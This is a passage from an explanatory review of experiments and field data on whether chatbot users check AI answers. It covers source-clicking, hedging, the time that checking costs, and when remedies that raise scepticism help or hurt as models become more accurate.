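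Participants' explanations suggest why "I" might help. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges, who more often blamed hard questions or conflicting information. A reader who thinks the AI may have failed has more reason to look elsewhere than one who thinks the question is hard for everyone. But "I" could presumably also make unjustified confidence more persuasive, so a rule about when a model may sound sure seems more useful than a ban on "I".

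### Do people check?

Sources can correct a mistake only if people read them. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had links but ignored them were right 24% of the time. Those who clicked were right more often, but still only 37% of the time, and they may have been more careful anyway.

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) tested whether an assistant's manner could encourage people to check its answers. Fifty-seven people in Europe had a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The assistant was either scientific, with statistics and references to experts, or friendly, with emojis and humour. One of its three replies contained a mistake, and each reply had two links to accurate pages. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions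 for a small bonus.

Two thirds of the participants clicked no source links. Whether the assistant was friendly or scientific had no significant effect on how often people agreed with it or how accurately they answered. People opened the source pages more often with the friendly version, but the effect varied with health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. Participants with high health literacy clicked more links with the friendly assistant, while those with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific one, perhaps because they found its language hard to follow.

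This is weak evidence for choosing a persona. Only 17 participants had low health literacy, and four people who each opened source pages more than 20 times accounted for at least 40% of all page views. One participant explained ignoring links by saying that the point of using a chatbot is to get everything in one place.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users check chatbot answers outside the laboratory. They collected 489,283 answers from real conversations, each with the user's next message, and had a language model sort the messages. In about 369,000 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases, and carried on without visible doubt in the rest. Scrutiny varied widely, and in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations,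 users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

The chatbots often mentioned evidence without linking to it. About 32% of their answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, since a small manual check suggests that a third of the detected appeals were mistaken detections. The 1.3% may be too low, because saved conversations can lose their links. Only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contained an address, yet its answers came with five to ten sources when Kim and colleagues used it to prepare their experiment.

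Users were slightly more likely to ask for support when an answer expressed uncertainty, which fits the experiments on hedging. But Biswas and Lin could not see whether people opened a link or searched elsewhere, and did not assess which answers were right. So their figures measure how often users visibly question answers, but not whether that is too rarely or too often.

### What checking costs

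People may have good reasons not to check AI advice. In Huang and Hong's experiment in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, 15 people judged ChatGPT's answers to 30 true-or-false questions about Alzheimer's disease. ChatGPT had answered 28 correctly. Participants judged each answer first on its own and later with ten web search results beside it. Adding the search results raised the average time per answer from 39 to 82 seconds.

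With the search results, people failed to accept 6.3 right answers on average, down from 8.4. They also accepted 1.5 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.0, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Checking therefore reduced underreliance and may have increased overreliance. People spent about 22 extra minutes to make 1.6 more correct judgments, or nearly 14 minutes for each one. Everyone saw the search results second, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the answers a second time.

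A warning label such as "AI can make mistakes" takes almost no effort to read, but it is the same on every answer, so it can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong and at best lowers trust in all of them. Checking takes time, but it can give the user information about a particular answer. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, too, only checking was linked to less belief in false claims. Checking still fails when the sources are misleading or the user misreads them, which is why access to the web did not prevent overreliance in the six-question experiment with a warm chatbot.

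### A moving target

As models improve, the right level of trust rises. A remedy that only makes people more sceptical can therefore help with a poor adviser and do harm with a good one. Suppose a remedy raises users' accuracy by *g* percentage points when the adviser is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the adviser is right. It improves accuracy overall only if the share of wrong answers is greater than:

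*l* / (*g* + *l*)

The table applies this to the two experiments by Kim and colleagues.

| Remedy | Change when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong | Helps if the share of wrong answers is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding sources to a bare answer | +6.2 | +10.0 | any |
| Adding a first-person hedge at random | −3.0 | +8.4 | above 26% |
| Adding a general hedge at random | −11.7 | +15.2 | above 43% |
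| Removing the explanation from an answer with sources | −6.5 | +8.7 | above 43% |

All of these remedies raised accuracy in the experiments, where half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower users' accuracy by 2.4 points and removing explanations would lower it by 5.7, while adding sources would still raise it by 6.4. These are rough estimates based on difficult yes-or-no questions, and people would probably respond differently to an adviser they had found to be reliable. A remedy that lowers overall accuracy could still be worthwhile where wrong advice is especially harmful.

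As a chatbot improves, checking its answers also catches fewer errors for the time spent. If a check takes 43 seconds and catches half of all errors, a user whose chatbot is wrong 10% of the time spends about 14 minutes for each error caught. If the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, catching an error takes almost two and a half hours. Few people would spend that long to avoid getting a trivia question wrong, but it could be worthwhile to avoid taking the wrong dose of a medicine. Designers could therefore require checks only when an answer could do serious harm or the model's confidence in it is low.
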